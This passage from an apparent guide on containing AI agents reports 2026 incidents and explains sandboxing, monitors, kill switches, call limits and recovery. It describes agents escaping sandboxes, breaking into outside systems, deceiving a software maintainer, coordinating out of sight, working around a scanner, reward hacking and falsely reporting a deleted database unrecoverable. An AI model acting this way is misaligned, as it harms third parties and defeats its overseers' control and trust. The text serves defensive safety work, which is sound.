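The simplest remedy is to install every package before the run and then disconnect the package service. This suits many scientific analyses, where the list of packages rarely changes. It's less convenient for a laboratory that tests models on thousands of different tasks, which is why OpenAI had used a package service.

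### Three incidents with three causes

The main facts come from the three organisations' own reports, with some details of Anthropic's case from press coverage. In all three cases, the agents were doing hacking exercises with some of their usual safeguards switched off so that testers could see what the models could do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of disclosure | 21 July | 30 July | 4 August |
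| Access intended | No internet, apart from a package service for installing software | No internet | Open internet, so that agents could download tools |
| Access that existed | The internet, through flaws in the package service | The internet, because a partner's environment was online by mistake | Open internet, as intended |
| Instructions | Solve the exercises, some of which may have had no solution | Solve the exercises. The prompt said that there was no internet access | Solve the exercise. The prompt did not say what was off limits online |
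| Harm | A break-in at Hugging Face, with the loss of credentials, private code and some data | Break-ins at real organisations, and a malicious package that ran on 15 systems | Deception of real people and attempts to plant malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm |
| Missing check | A barrier that did not depend on the package service, and a firm response to early warnings | A test of the boundary before the runs | Limits on what agents could do online, and monitoring during the runs |

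OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some looked for the answers instead, and guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. According to OpenAI, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran programs on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

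There had been problems with the package service for weeks. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using it to exchange messages and agents accessing the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. The service crashed on 4 July under the agents' traffic. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the holes it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents accessed the internet again through a different hole.

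OpenAI had evidently treated the problem as a series of flaws to repair. Each repair was reasonable, but the agents were still looking for a way out, and the environment still depended on one service to contain them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the crash also didn't know how much the agents had been communicating.

The agents had a strong reason to look elsewhere for answers. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. This suggests that a team can reduce the risk of agents breaking out by choosing its tasks better, though it doesn't prove that impossible tasks cause breakouts. Agents also spend longer on hard tasks,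 which gives them more time to explore.

OpenAI also reports that the agents' prompts were short and generic. In preliminary experiments after the incident, using the fuller instructions and harness from its commercial products reduced the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that written limits can have a large effect, though OpenAI measured it on its own models and changed the harness as well as the prompt.

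Anthropic's models did not have to break through anything to get online. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its past tests, which is how it found the six affected runs among 141,006. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* names the partner that ran the environments as Irregular, a security company, and describes how three models behaved with the same kind of open connection:

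- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. It recognised that the site belonged to an active business, decided that this was part of the exercise and took credentials and several hundred rows from a live database.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour. The model had noted that doing this for real would be wrong, but concluded that its surroundings were simulated.
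- An unreleased research model broke into an outside application, then worked out that its target had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped.

The research model stopped only after a break-in, but its decision shows that an agent can sometimes notice a boundary error in time to limit the damage. The other two models had similar clues and explained them away. According to InfoQ, Anthropic first described the incidents as failures of operations rather than of alignment, meaning how well the models' aims match what their developers intend. By the end of August, Anthropic blamed both operations and alignment. It said that its models had shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

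AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a single exercise with seven models. AISI's virtual machines worked, but in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts on a public site, and later agents found and used them. The 21% therefore probably overstates how often a fresh agent would have acted outside the scope of the test.

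In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow because it depended on someone's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to test them under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The legal news service Out-Law, citing AISI's technical report, writes that the agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". Some prompts also contained an error that led agents to believe they could not solve the exercise without leaving its scope. Agents also misbehaved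 in runs where they had everything they needed, so the error does not fully explain their behaviour.

The connection test would have exposed the mistake in Anthropic's case, but AISI would have learned nothing new from running it. OpenAI's environment might well have passed the test, because direct requests to the internet failed there as intended.

### Anthropic's rules for outside testers

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices that Anthropic also follows. The practices don't apply to customers who use its ordinary, safeguarded models, but most would suit any team that gives an agent risky work.

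By default, tests run in a sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester must first determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its scope.

The second is to verify this configuration before every evaluation, since settings may have changed. For the laboratory's agent, a short program could try to reach a few outside addresses from within the sandbox and cancel the run if any of them responds.

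Testers should also have the model check the sandbox's boundary. The model first reviews the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the internet stays disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Anthropic recommends doing this at length before an evaluation with hundreds or thousands of runs, because a rare escape becomes likely over that many attempts. Of all the rules, this one had the best chance of finding the flaws in OpenAI's package service beforehand. It works only if the test copy includes the same supporting services as the real environment.

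Testers should then confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents that can't reach their target or finish their task often look for another way, as happened at OpenAI and AISI. This is hard to do for the tests that matter most, since testers checking whether a model can do something new may not have a solution to check. A solvable task can also be too hard for the model being tested. In those cases, it may help to give the agent an acceptable way to report that it is stuck, as the Siren experiments did.

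The prompt should list the targets, permitted actions and network limits, and phrase them as instructions. For example, Anthropic suggests writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access".

The second sentence becomes false if somebody has left the connection open. When that happened, Anthropic's models tended to take live websites for part of the simulation. The first sentence remains valid whether or not the connection works, so finding a live website gives the agent no reason to doubt it. Using the first sentence is an improvement that takes no extra work, though it is still only a written limit.

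Anthropic also wants a monitor that can see the stated scope to watch each run and end it if the agent goes beyond that scope.

Australia's government published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, on 12 November 2026. It covers similar work, namely tests of cyber skills in which an agent can run code or use tools, credentials or a network, or in which testers have reduced the model's safeguards. It doesn't cover everyday use of agents. The guidance warns against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model, which usefully balances Anthropic's attention to wording.

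Anthropic gives testers a configuration to adopt, while the Australian guidance starts with threat modelling, in which a team works out how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. A team that did this carefully would consider what an agent could make its package service do, even if the approved configuration allowed that service. The guidance also recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsals of emergency shutdown, and it is addressed to senior leaders, who can require these measures before a test begins. Anthropic's rules are more specific about the tests, so a team could use the Australian guidance to decide what to protect and Anthropic's list to prepare each run.

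### OpenAI's incident of 20 September

After July, OpenAI replaced live internet access with an "offline world" of saved web pages when training its most advanced models. On 20 September, a research model got out of this offline environment during training.

Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes a model that was given the task of identifying the author of a blog post from clues. The search tool returned nothing useful, and the environment blocked the model's attempts to reach search engines directly. The model then found a misconfigured network service that gave it limited outside access, and used it to question a public chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and a person cancelled the run about two and a half hours later.

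The consequences were minor compared with July, but the way out was again through a service that the environment needed to function. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and had teams of its own agents attack copies of its research environment.

Business Standard reports that OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, and that the agents found flaws in almost all of them, which gave the agents limited forms of internet access. The agents also got out of virtual machines and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, found a way for supposedly separate agents to communicate through the hardware they shared.

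In a more reassuring summary, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from the company's monitors. Both accounts can be true if the routes were narrow, difficult to use or easy to notice. In that case, OpenAI's claim depends on its monitors as well as on the environment's isolation.

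METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Training resumed on 1 October. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it would continue to train its frontier models, and run most of its evaluations, without live internet access until better safeguards justify more access. It has not specified those safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks earlier.

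"Without internet access" is a little misleading, since Diario TI notes that the system still has some outside connections for running and monitoring experiments. The phrase means that none of these connections is supposed to let the model reach a live website. A research team that describes its own environment as offline should check whether it means that there are no outside connections at all, or only that none is supposed to reach live websites.

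### Whether sandboxing is enough

The case for sandboxes is stronger than it looks from the headlines. Only one of the three summer incidents began with agents breaking through a technical barrier. Anthropic later searched the records of its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling to reach outside resources, although models had used various misconfigurations. AISI's agents didn't try to break out.

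Some of OpenAI's trouble also looks like ordinary neglect. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July without patching a flaw in the underlying operating system that had been public for weeks. A defender of sandboxing could argue from this that the method works but people have used it carelessly.

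An obvious objection is that people will keep making careless mistakes, and agents are getting better at finding the resulting flaws. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who suspected that GPT-5.6-Cyber could get out of an ordinary virtual machine and confirmed it by experiment. The tester blames the amount of software in a standard virtual machine, since even a simulated display adds code that may have flaws. This is as much a reason to remove unneeded features, such as the display for an agent that only runs statistics, as it is a reason not to rely on virtual machines.

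Green's essay also raises a problem that stronger isolation alone would not solve. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he discusses OpenAI's agents, which left instructions for each other in a shared package store even though each had its own sandbox. Those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that this behavior supplies the two halves of a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. One half is a message that takes over an agent, and the other is an agent that will pass the message on. The same thing could happen through email or shared documents among agents that different people had set up separately.

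OpenAI gives an example of how such a message can work. One agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's system would be unauthorised, and paused. Another then posted an order to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. Green says nobody has yet seen a self-copying message outside experiments, so the worm is still a prediction. But many research groups already have the conditions for one, because their agents read and write in the same project folder. A team can reduce the risk by giving each agent a separate place to write and having software or a person check what passes between the agents.

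A sandbox also can't stop an agent from misusing a service it is supposed to use. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an agent that was allowed to call a gym's booking service, with no limit on whose reservation it could change.

At the other extreme, James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali propose Guillotine, a much stricter system for containing powerful models (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It combines special isolation software, limits enforced by hardware, emergency mechanisms like those of a nuclear power station, and an air gap, which means no network connection at all. An air gap would have prevented all three summer incidents, as long as nobody bridged it.

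Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, doubts that a company could work this way. According to InfoCom, he argued that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them, and he questioned whether the safety gain would justify that burden for a company acting alone. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer said that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments and need many different resources to do so. OpenAI later answered part of this objection by taking the models offline without moving the researchers, but it had to keep the connections in which its agents then found flaws.

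OpenAI has concluded that sandboxing alone can't contain highly capable models. It relies on sandboxes and monitoring most heavily during training, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, and gives more weight to alignment and other controls as the model gains access.

That seems right for models that can discover new flaws in software. But when a scientific team runs a routine analysis, its agent is much more likely to use access that someone left open than to break out of its sandbox, so the team will usually gain more from checking its settings and removing unneeded services than from buying stronger isolation. If the agent needs neither the internet nor a shared service, a plain sandbox without either may well be enough.

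### What tests lose when they go offline

AISI gave its agents internet access because a test that withholds ordinary tools may underestimate what a model can do. In EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI says that a live connection is also useful in training, for teaching models to browse, but that it gives a capable, misaligned agent opportunities to affect systems beyond the company's control.

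Saved pages can replace part of what an agent loses without internet access. They let it practise searching and reading, and they make experiments easier to repeat because every run uses the same pages. They are a poor substitute when the agent needs current information or when the task depends on how a real service or person responds. A model that does well offline may therefore still behave unexpectedly when it first gets access to the live internet.

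OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought great cost and delays to its research, because staff had to review workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

Blocking internet access can create some of the pressure that leads agents to look for a way out. According to OpenAI, an agent in training on 8 May received a spreadsheet task that referred to files stored online. The environment blocked the internet, which unintentionally made the task impossible. The agent persisted and eventually tried to reach the internet through the package service. September's search for the blog author followed the same pattern, and OpenAI found more generally that its models probed their surroundings most when expected tools or internet access were missing.

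Training a model on saved web pages may also make it more likely to believe that a real website is simulated. Mythos 5 published its malicious package because it had decided that its surroundings were simulated. Nobody appears to have tested whether this kind of training has that effect, but the possibility is a reason to train and test models on the assumption that any website might be real.

AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber exercises, as it already had for its other evaluations, and will require testers to justify internet access each time. The controls could let an agent download a tool from an approved site but prevent it from opening accounts or sending messages elsewhere.

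Many scientific projects can avoid most of this drawback because their agents need particular sources, not the whole internet. If the laboratory's agent has to compare new readings with published ones, a researcher can download the published tables first, record the date and put them in the sandbox. Before disconnecting the sandbox, she should open every file and link that the task mentions, since the agent couldn't finish the job if a table were missing.

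## Stopping an agent, undoing its actions and deciding to restart

Careful preparation makes an agent less likely to try to escape its restrictions, but the team still needs a way to stop it. In OpenAI's 20 September incident, a human reviewer acknowledged the monitor's alert, yet the run went on for about two and a half hours. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the failure of the automatic stop caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

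### What each kind of stop leaves running

Suppose the laboratory's agent starts changing rows that belong to another group. It has already launched a helper to check units and started a program on a shared server that recalculates old results. The team could stop the agent in several ways, but each would leave something running.

| Stop | What happens | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking one action | Software refuses a single tool call, such as an edit to another group's row | The agent, which may try another route to the same result |
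| Ending the run | The harness stops working on the task | Programs that the agent started elsewhere, and helpers with runs of their own |
| Revoking credentials | Services refuse the agent's requests | The model, any program that needs no login and, on some services, sessions that are already open |
| Stopping the model's output | The computers that run the model generate nothing more for this job | Programs and instruments that are carrying out earlier commands |
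| Pausing a whole programme | The organisation halts a class of runs | Work outside that class, and anything that earlier runs left on other systems |

If the team only ended the run, the recalculation program could continue on the server for hours. If it only revoked the agent's repository credential, the program could no longer save to the repository but could still overwrite files on the server. The team would probably have to do both and then find the program. Finding it is much easier if the harness keeps a list of everything the agent starts.

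A team that uses a hosted model can stop sending it requests, though it can't switch off the computers that generate the output. This works only if every request passes through software that the team controls. If the agent runs on the provider's service, the team depends on the provider's stop button and should test it before giving the agent important work.

If an agent has set a laboratory heater to 60°C, revoking the agent's credential leaves the heater at 60°C with no software monitoring it. The laboratory therefore has to decide beforehand what each device does when commands stop arriving. A heater could switch itself off after a few minutes without contact, but a robotic arm holding a sample should probably stay where it is.

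Even a pause across a whole programme can leave a lot of work running. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face incident, the company halted its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more restricted way to run code fairly soon afterwards. In August, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly because OpenAI needed them to test its new safeguards.

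### Limits that work when nobody is watching

Somebody or something has to notice a problem before it can use any of these stops. A limit set in advance on time, spending, actions or agents works without that. If an agent may make at most *A* tool calls, run for time *T* and spend *B*, and each call takes time *τ* and costs *c*, then the number of calls it can make is at most

min(*A*, *T*/*τ*, *B*/*c*)

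For the laboratory's agent, the limits might be 300 calls, four hours and $20. If the agent makes one call every 10 seconds at 5 cents each, it will reach 300 calls after 50 minutes and $15, so the call limit takes effect first in an ordinary run. The other limits matter when the agent's behaviour changes. If it is waiting for a program that has hung, it makes no calls and spends nothing, so only the time limit will end the run. If it starts sending the model very large files, it may reach the spending limit after 20 calls.

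Limiting each agent's calls does little to limit the total if agents can start other agents. Suppose each agent can make 300 calls, and the first agent launches three helpers that each launch three more. The task then has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 agents, which can make 3,900 calls in total. Separate limits add up in the same way as the separate permissions that let two helpers, each allowed to buy one item, buy two. The team therefore needs a cap on the number of agents and one shared count of calls for the whole task.

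These limits have to be set in the harness or by the provider, where the agent can't change them. They can also damage data by stopping an agent halfway through a conversion from grams to milligrams, which would leave a table with both units. Having the agent work on a separate branch avoids this, because nobody merges the half-finished version. A sensible way to choose the limits is to watch a few ordinary runs and set each limit somewhat above the highest value observed, so that a run that reaches one is unusual enough to be worth checking.

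These limits mainly control how long an agent can repeat a mistake before anyone finds it. They don't replace restrictions on what the agent may do, because a single tool call can delete a database.

### Monitors that block and monitors that alert

In August 2026, Anthropic deployed a classifier in its internal evaluations to check whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or getting internet access unexpectedly. If so, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

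Before then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. These reviews can reveal patterns and help to fix the next run, but they can't prevent the actions they find. They may also find an action late, or miss it if the transcript isn't in the sample. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a fabricated tip on 18 July that went undetected for 72 days.

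False alarms do more harm when a monitor blocks first. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands, which is tolerable when the agent can carry on afterwards. If every wrongful block ended the task, a run of 300 harmless calls would have about a 30% chance of finishing (0.996³⁰⁰), assuming the errors are independent. To lose only 1% of such runs, the monitor could make no more than about one error in 30,000 calls. A monitor that ends tasks therefore has to look for a few serious problems, as Anthropic's does, and leave doubtful cases to a slower review.

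A slower monitor can review a whole session and detect when individually harmless steps add up to something nobody approved. By then the steps have already happened, and a person still has to take the alert seriously. OpenAI's on-call staff let the tests continue after the alarm in June. Similarly, Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

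Monitoring a model is harder during training because the model is still learning. If blocking an action lowers its reward, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding the action. Anthropic says it modified its training classifier to avoid creating this incentive, but it doesn't describe the change.

Many monitors also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune that the company designs its training to minimise the chance that models learn to lie in their chain of thought. A research team can avoid part of the problem by having its monitor check what the agent did, such as which files it opened, and treat the agent's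 written reasoning as extra information.

### How many actions fit into the delay

Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have a target of 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are supposed to pause the activity if they can't. The rule is right not to require proof that something is wrong before a pause, because people tend to wait for such proof when stopping a run would be expensive.

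The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, which is a word or a piece of one. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. In August, it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, the model that it suspected of having critical hacking abilities.

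OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. Monitoring 40% of a company's model use would raise the total by about 8%. At a similar rate, a laboratory that spends $1,000 a month on an agent would pay another $200. That seems cheap if the agent has access to an irreplaceable dataset, but a waste if it works on copies.

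On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

1. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.
2. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique ID from Control Room.
3. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends that ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue.
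4. To stop the job, a monitoring system sends Control Room a termination request with the ID.
5. Control Room records the job as terminated, and the engine refuses its later requests.

OpenAI built the stop into the inference engine because researchers write their own job code and change it constantly, so an ordinary edit could remove a safety check placed there. There are far fewer engines, and they all work in much the same way. The stop also works regardless of the job's code, because the engine stops responding to the job's requests.

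Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after an instruction to stop. OpenAI attributes this delay to caching. The system reuses a recent permission for a short time because checking every request would give Control Room an enormous number of checks to handle. OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate the delay.

Put together, the two August targets and the November maximum give

1,800 s + 1,800 s + 35 s = 3,635 s

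An agent that acts every 10 seconds would take about 363 actions in that time, and a hundred such agents in parallel would take over 36,000. The three figures are targets and limits that OpenAI published on different dates, so their sum is not a measured response time. The sum also leaves out the time monitoring takes to flag the activity. If that took 15 minutes, as in September, each agent would have taken another 90 actions.

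The 35 seconds are less than 1% of the total. Almost all of the delay comes from raising the alert and deciding what to do about it, so removing the human decision would save much more time than a faster switch. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that the monitor, which is itself a model, can order Control Room to stop a job. The agent could then take only three more actions after the order, but false alarms would stop jobs that nobody had looked at. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond. This is a good reason to let software stop the few things that can't wait, such as an unexpected connection to the internet, and let people restart the run if the stop was a mistake.

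Control Room is also fail-closed, meaning that if the service breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse every request until it returns. According to The Insider, this already applied to research on the most advanced models when OpenAI announced the system, and would extend to the rest within days. With this design, a fault in one service can halt all of a company's research. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, because Control Room can't stop a model whose engine isn't connected to it.

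A small team can easily copy most of this design. It can send all of its agents' requests through one gateway that holds a list of current tasks and refuses any task not on it. The team can then stop a task by removing it from the list. The laboratory would still have to find the program on its shared server, because the gateway, like Control Room, stops only the model.

### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

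OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a full cycle of stopping, repairing and restarting. The general-purpose model could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI let a limited group of staff use it under monitoring. Earlier models had usually given up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often kept trying.

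In one internal evaluation, an OpenAI model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a considerable improvement, which OpenAI had told it to post only to the company's Slack. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then publishing its method. A half-hour time limit would have ended the run before the model published anything, but it would also have defeated the purpose of a model built for long tasks.

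In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner blocked its first attempt. The model then worked around the scanner and openly described doing so in its comments and reasoning. OpenAI's controls mostly checked one action at a time, and each of these steps could look acceptable on its own.

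OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, after finding that its models tended to lose track of them. It gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that checks the whole session for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user.

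The user then decides whether the model may continue. This is practical because the user knows the task best and can recognise a false alarm. But the user also wants the result and may have waited two days for it, so for a serious boundary violation, OpenAI's later rule of paging the safety and security teams seems safer than leaving the decision to the user.

OpenAI tested the monitor by recreating a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. These caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model logged in to other running machines that belonged to the same user, and tried to log in to colleagues' machines, without a good reason. In another, its programs had frozen, and it issued a command that would have ended every process it was allowed to end on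 that machine, but the command timed out. "Low severity" is a generous rating for the second case, because the outcome depended on luck. The case also shows why a monitor shouldn't run on a machine where the agent can shut it down.

The test was also small, and OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases or the share that the safeguards caught. A model may not repeat a bad action when it is rerun, so a rerun with no alerts may not show whether the monitor works. If a model misbehaves in 20% of reruns, there is about an 11% chance that ten reruns will include no misbehaviour. A team should feed the recorded actions to the monitor, which tests it more reliably, and also rerun the model, which is the only way to find out whether the model's behaviour has changed.

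OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That result applies only to that deployment. A week before the report, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation, and the company later acknowledged that its monitoring at the time hadn't covered every training run or use of tools.

### The guide from three US agencies

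On 16 October 2026, NIST, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a guide to handling incidents with agents in training and testing, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The voluntary guide is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though its ten practices can also apply to organisations that only use such agents.

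National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting what the agencies call control incidents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the operator's means of oversight. An event that only comes close to this is a near-miss. Unlike an ordinary cyberattack, which targets the organisation's system, a control incident originates in the AI system.

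An action that results from prompt injection or a deliberately sabotaged model counts as instructed, so it isn't a control incident by itself. This distinction is almost the same as the one between overreach and an attack. It helps a team investigate the cause, but it shouldn't delay stopping the agent. When an agent is sending out a partner's data, the team has to cut the connection before it can know whether hidden text caused this.

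The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. They recommend monitoring the model, the harness, the machine and the network, and placing "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm if an agent touches them. For example, a laboratory could put a file with an attractive name in a folder its agent has no reason to open. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* adds that operators should use several monitoring models, ideally from different families, so that they can check one another. Operators should also test the monitors against attack, because the agent's output may contain text designed to exploit them.

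When an incident happens, the operator should automatically shut down the affected run and, depending on the severity, pause training or tests of similar agents, which may share the same flaw. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also want a shutdown policy for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Few research teams will have thought about this. At least for agents that can change or send anything important, the safe choice is to stop the agent when its monitor stops, which is how Control Room handles its own failures.

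The guide may be weakest on the part of an agent's work that depends on logins. The TechRadar piece objects that the recommended monitoring leaves out identities, tokens and similar permissions, which agents in everyday use need to do their work. Its author's company sells security services, but the objection is sound, because a laboratory that uses a hosted agent may not be able to see the model or the machine it runs on, but can usually see which account logged in to its repository and what that account did.

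### Undoing what the agent did

Recovery depends on a restore point, a saved state of the data, code or training run that the team can return to. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming-tools company. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. It deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore it. He tried anyway and got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

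Lemkin's freeze was a written limit, so the agent's credential still allowed the deletion. He recovered the data because a usable copy existed and he didn't accept the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. That claim might have been true if the credential had also allowed the agent to delete the copies. A restore point should therefore belong to an account the agent can't use, ideally on a service that prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a copy before a set date. The team should also restore one occasionally to check that it works.

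The team needs a backup copy from before the fault. With daily copies, restoring loses about 12 hours of work on average if someone notices the fault at once. But if nobody notices for 72 days and the team keeps 30 days of copies, every copy contains the fault. It's better to keep some older copies, such as one a month for a year, than to keep only recent ones. Restoring also removes colleagues' correct work from after the fault, so the team has to compare the versions and put the good changes back.

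AI developers can do the same with a model. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking in a training run for Mythos Preview, meaning that the model was getting rewards without doing its tasks properly. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept adding more and more disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic went back three days to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) that didn't have these habits. It also changed the training environments, because otherwise the model would probably have learned them again.

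This rollback could be almost complete because the behaviour was still confined to a training run. But simply penalising behaviour that a monitor catches during training may teach the model to hide it, so the three agencies recommend recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect later.

Returning to a restore point doesn't take back a stolen password. The agencies recommend revoking every credential that the agent accessed and rebuilding the affected environments from verified versions. A cautious team will replace every credential that the agent could have read, since its logs may not record each read. The order matters here. If the team puts new credentials into the old environment, a program or hidden instruction that the agent left there could get hold of them too. A workable order is to:

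1. cut the agent off and revoke its credentials;
2. copy the logs and the state of the environment to a place the agent can't reach;
3. rebuild the environment from a verified version, including the agent's stored memory;
4. issue new credentials.

Teams in a hurry tend to rebuild without copying the evidence first, which erases it. The agencies want operators to preserve the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints, environments and network logs as far as an investigation requires. They also want records of actions the controls rejected, because these show what the agent was trying to do before it succeeded. People should verify the key facts and use models from a different family as a further check.

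The best evidence often comes from the system that received the agent's requests, since the agent doesn't write that system's log. The TechRadar piece recommends treating an agent's account as an unverified claim. Lemkin should have treated the message about his database this way, and eventually did. National Law Review notes that keeping so many records can conflict with privacy duties and retention schedules. A project with patient data needs to settle this with its custodian before an incident.

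A team can't restore other people's systems from its own backups. OpenAI quickly closed its model's submission to the NanoGPT speedrun, but other participants had already seen it, and six later records cited it. Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of those records after reading the submission during another company's test. The leak helped people in this case, but nobody could have undone it if it had caused harm.

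If an agent has changed someone else's server, the team running the agent shouldn't log in again to clean up, because that would be another intrusion. The server's owner has to make the repairs and needs to know when the agent was there, which accounts it used and what it created or altered. The agencies recommend giving timelines and transcripts to the owner's incident responders. The clean-up also protects the team's later runs, since new agents may use what an earlier one left behind, as happened at AISI.

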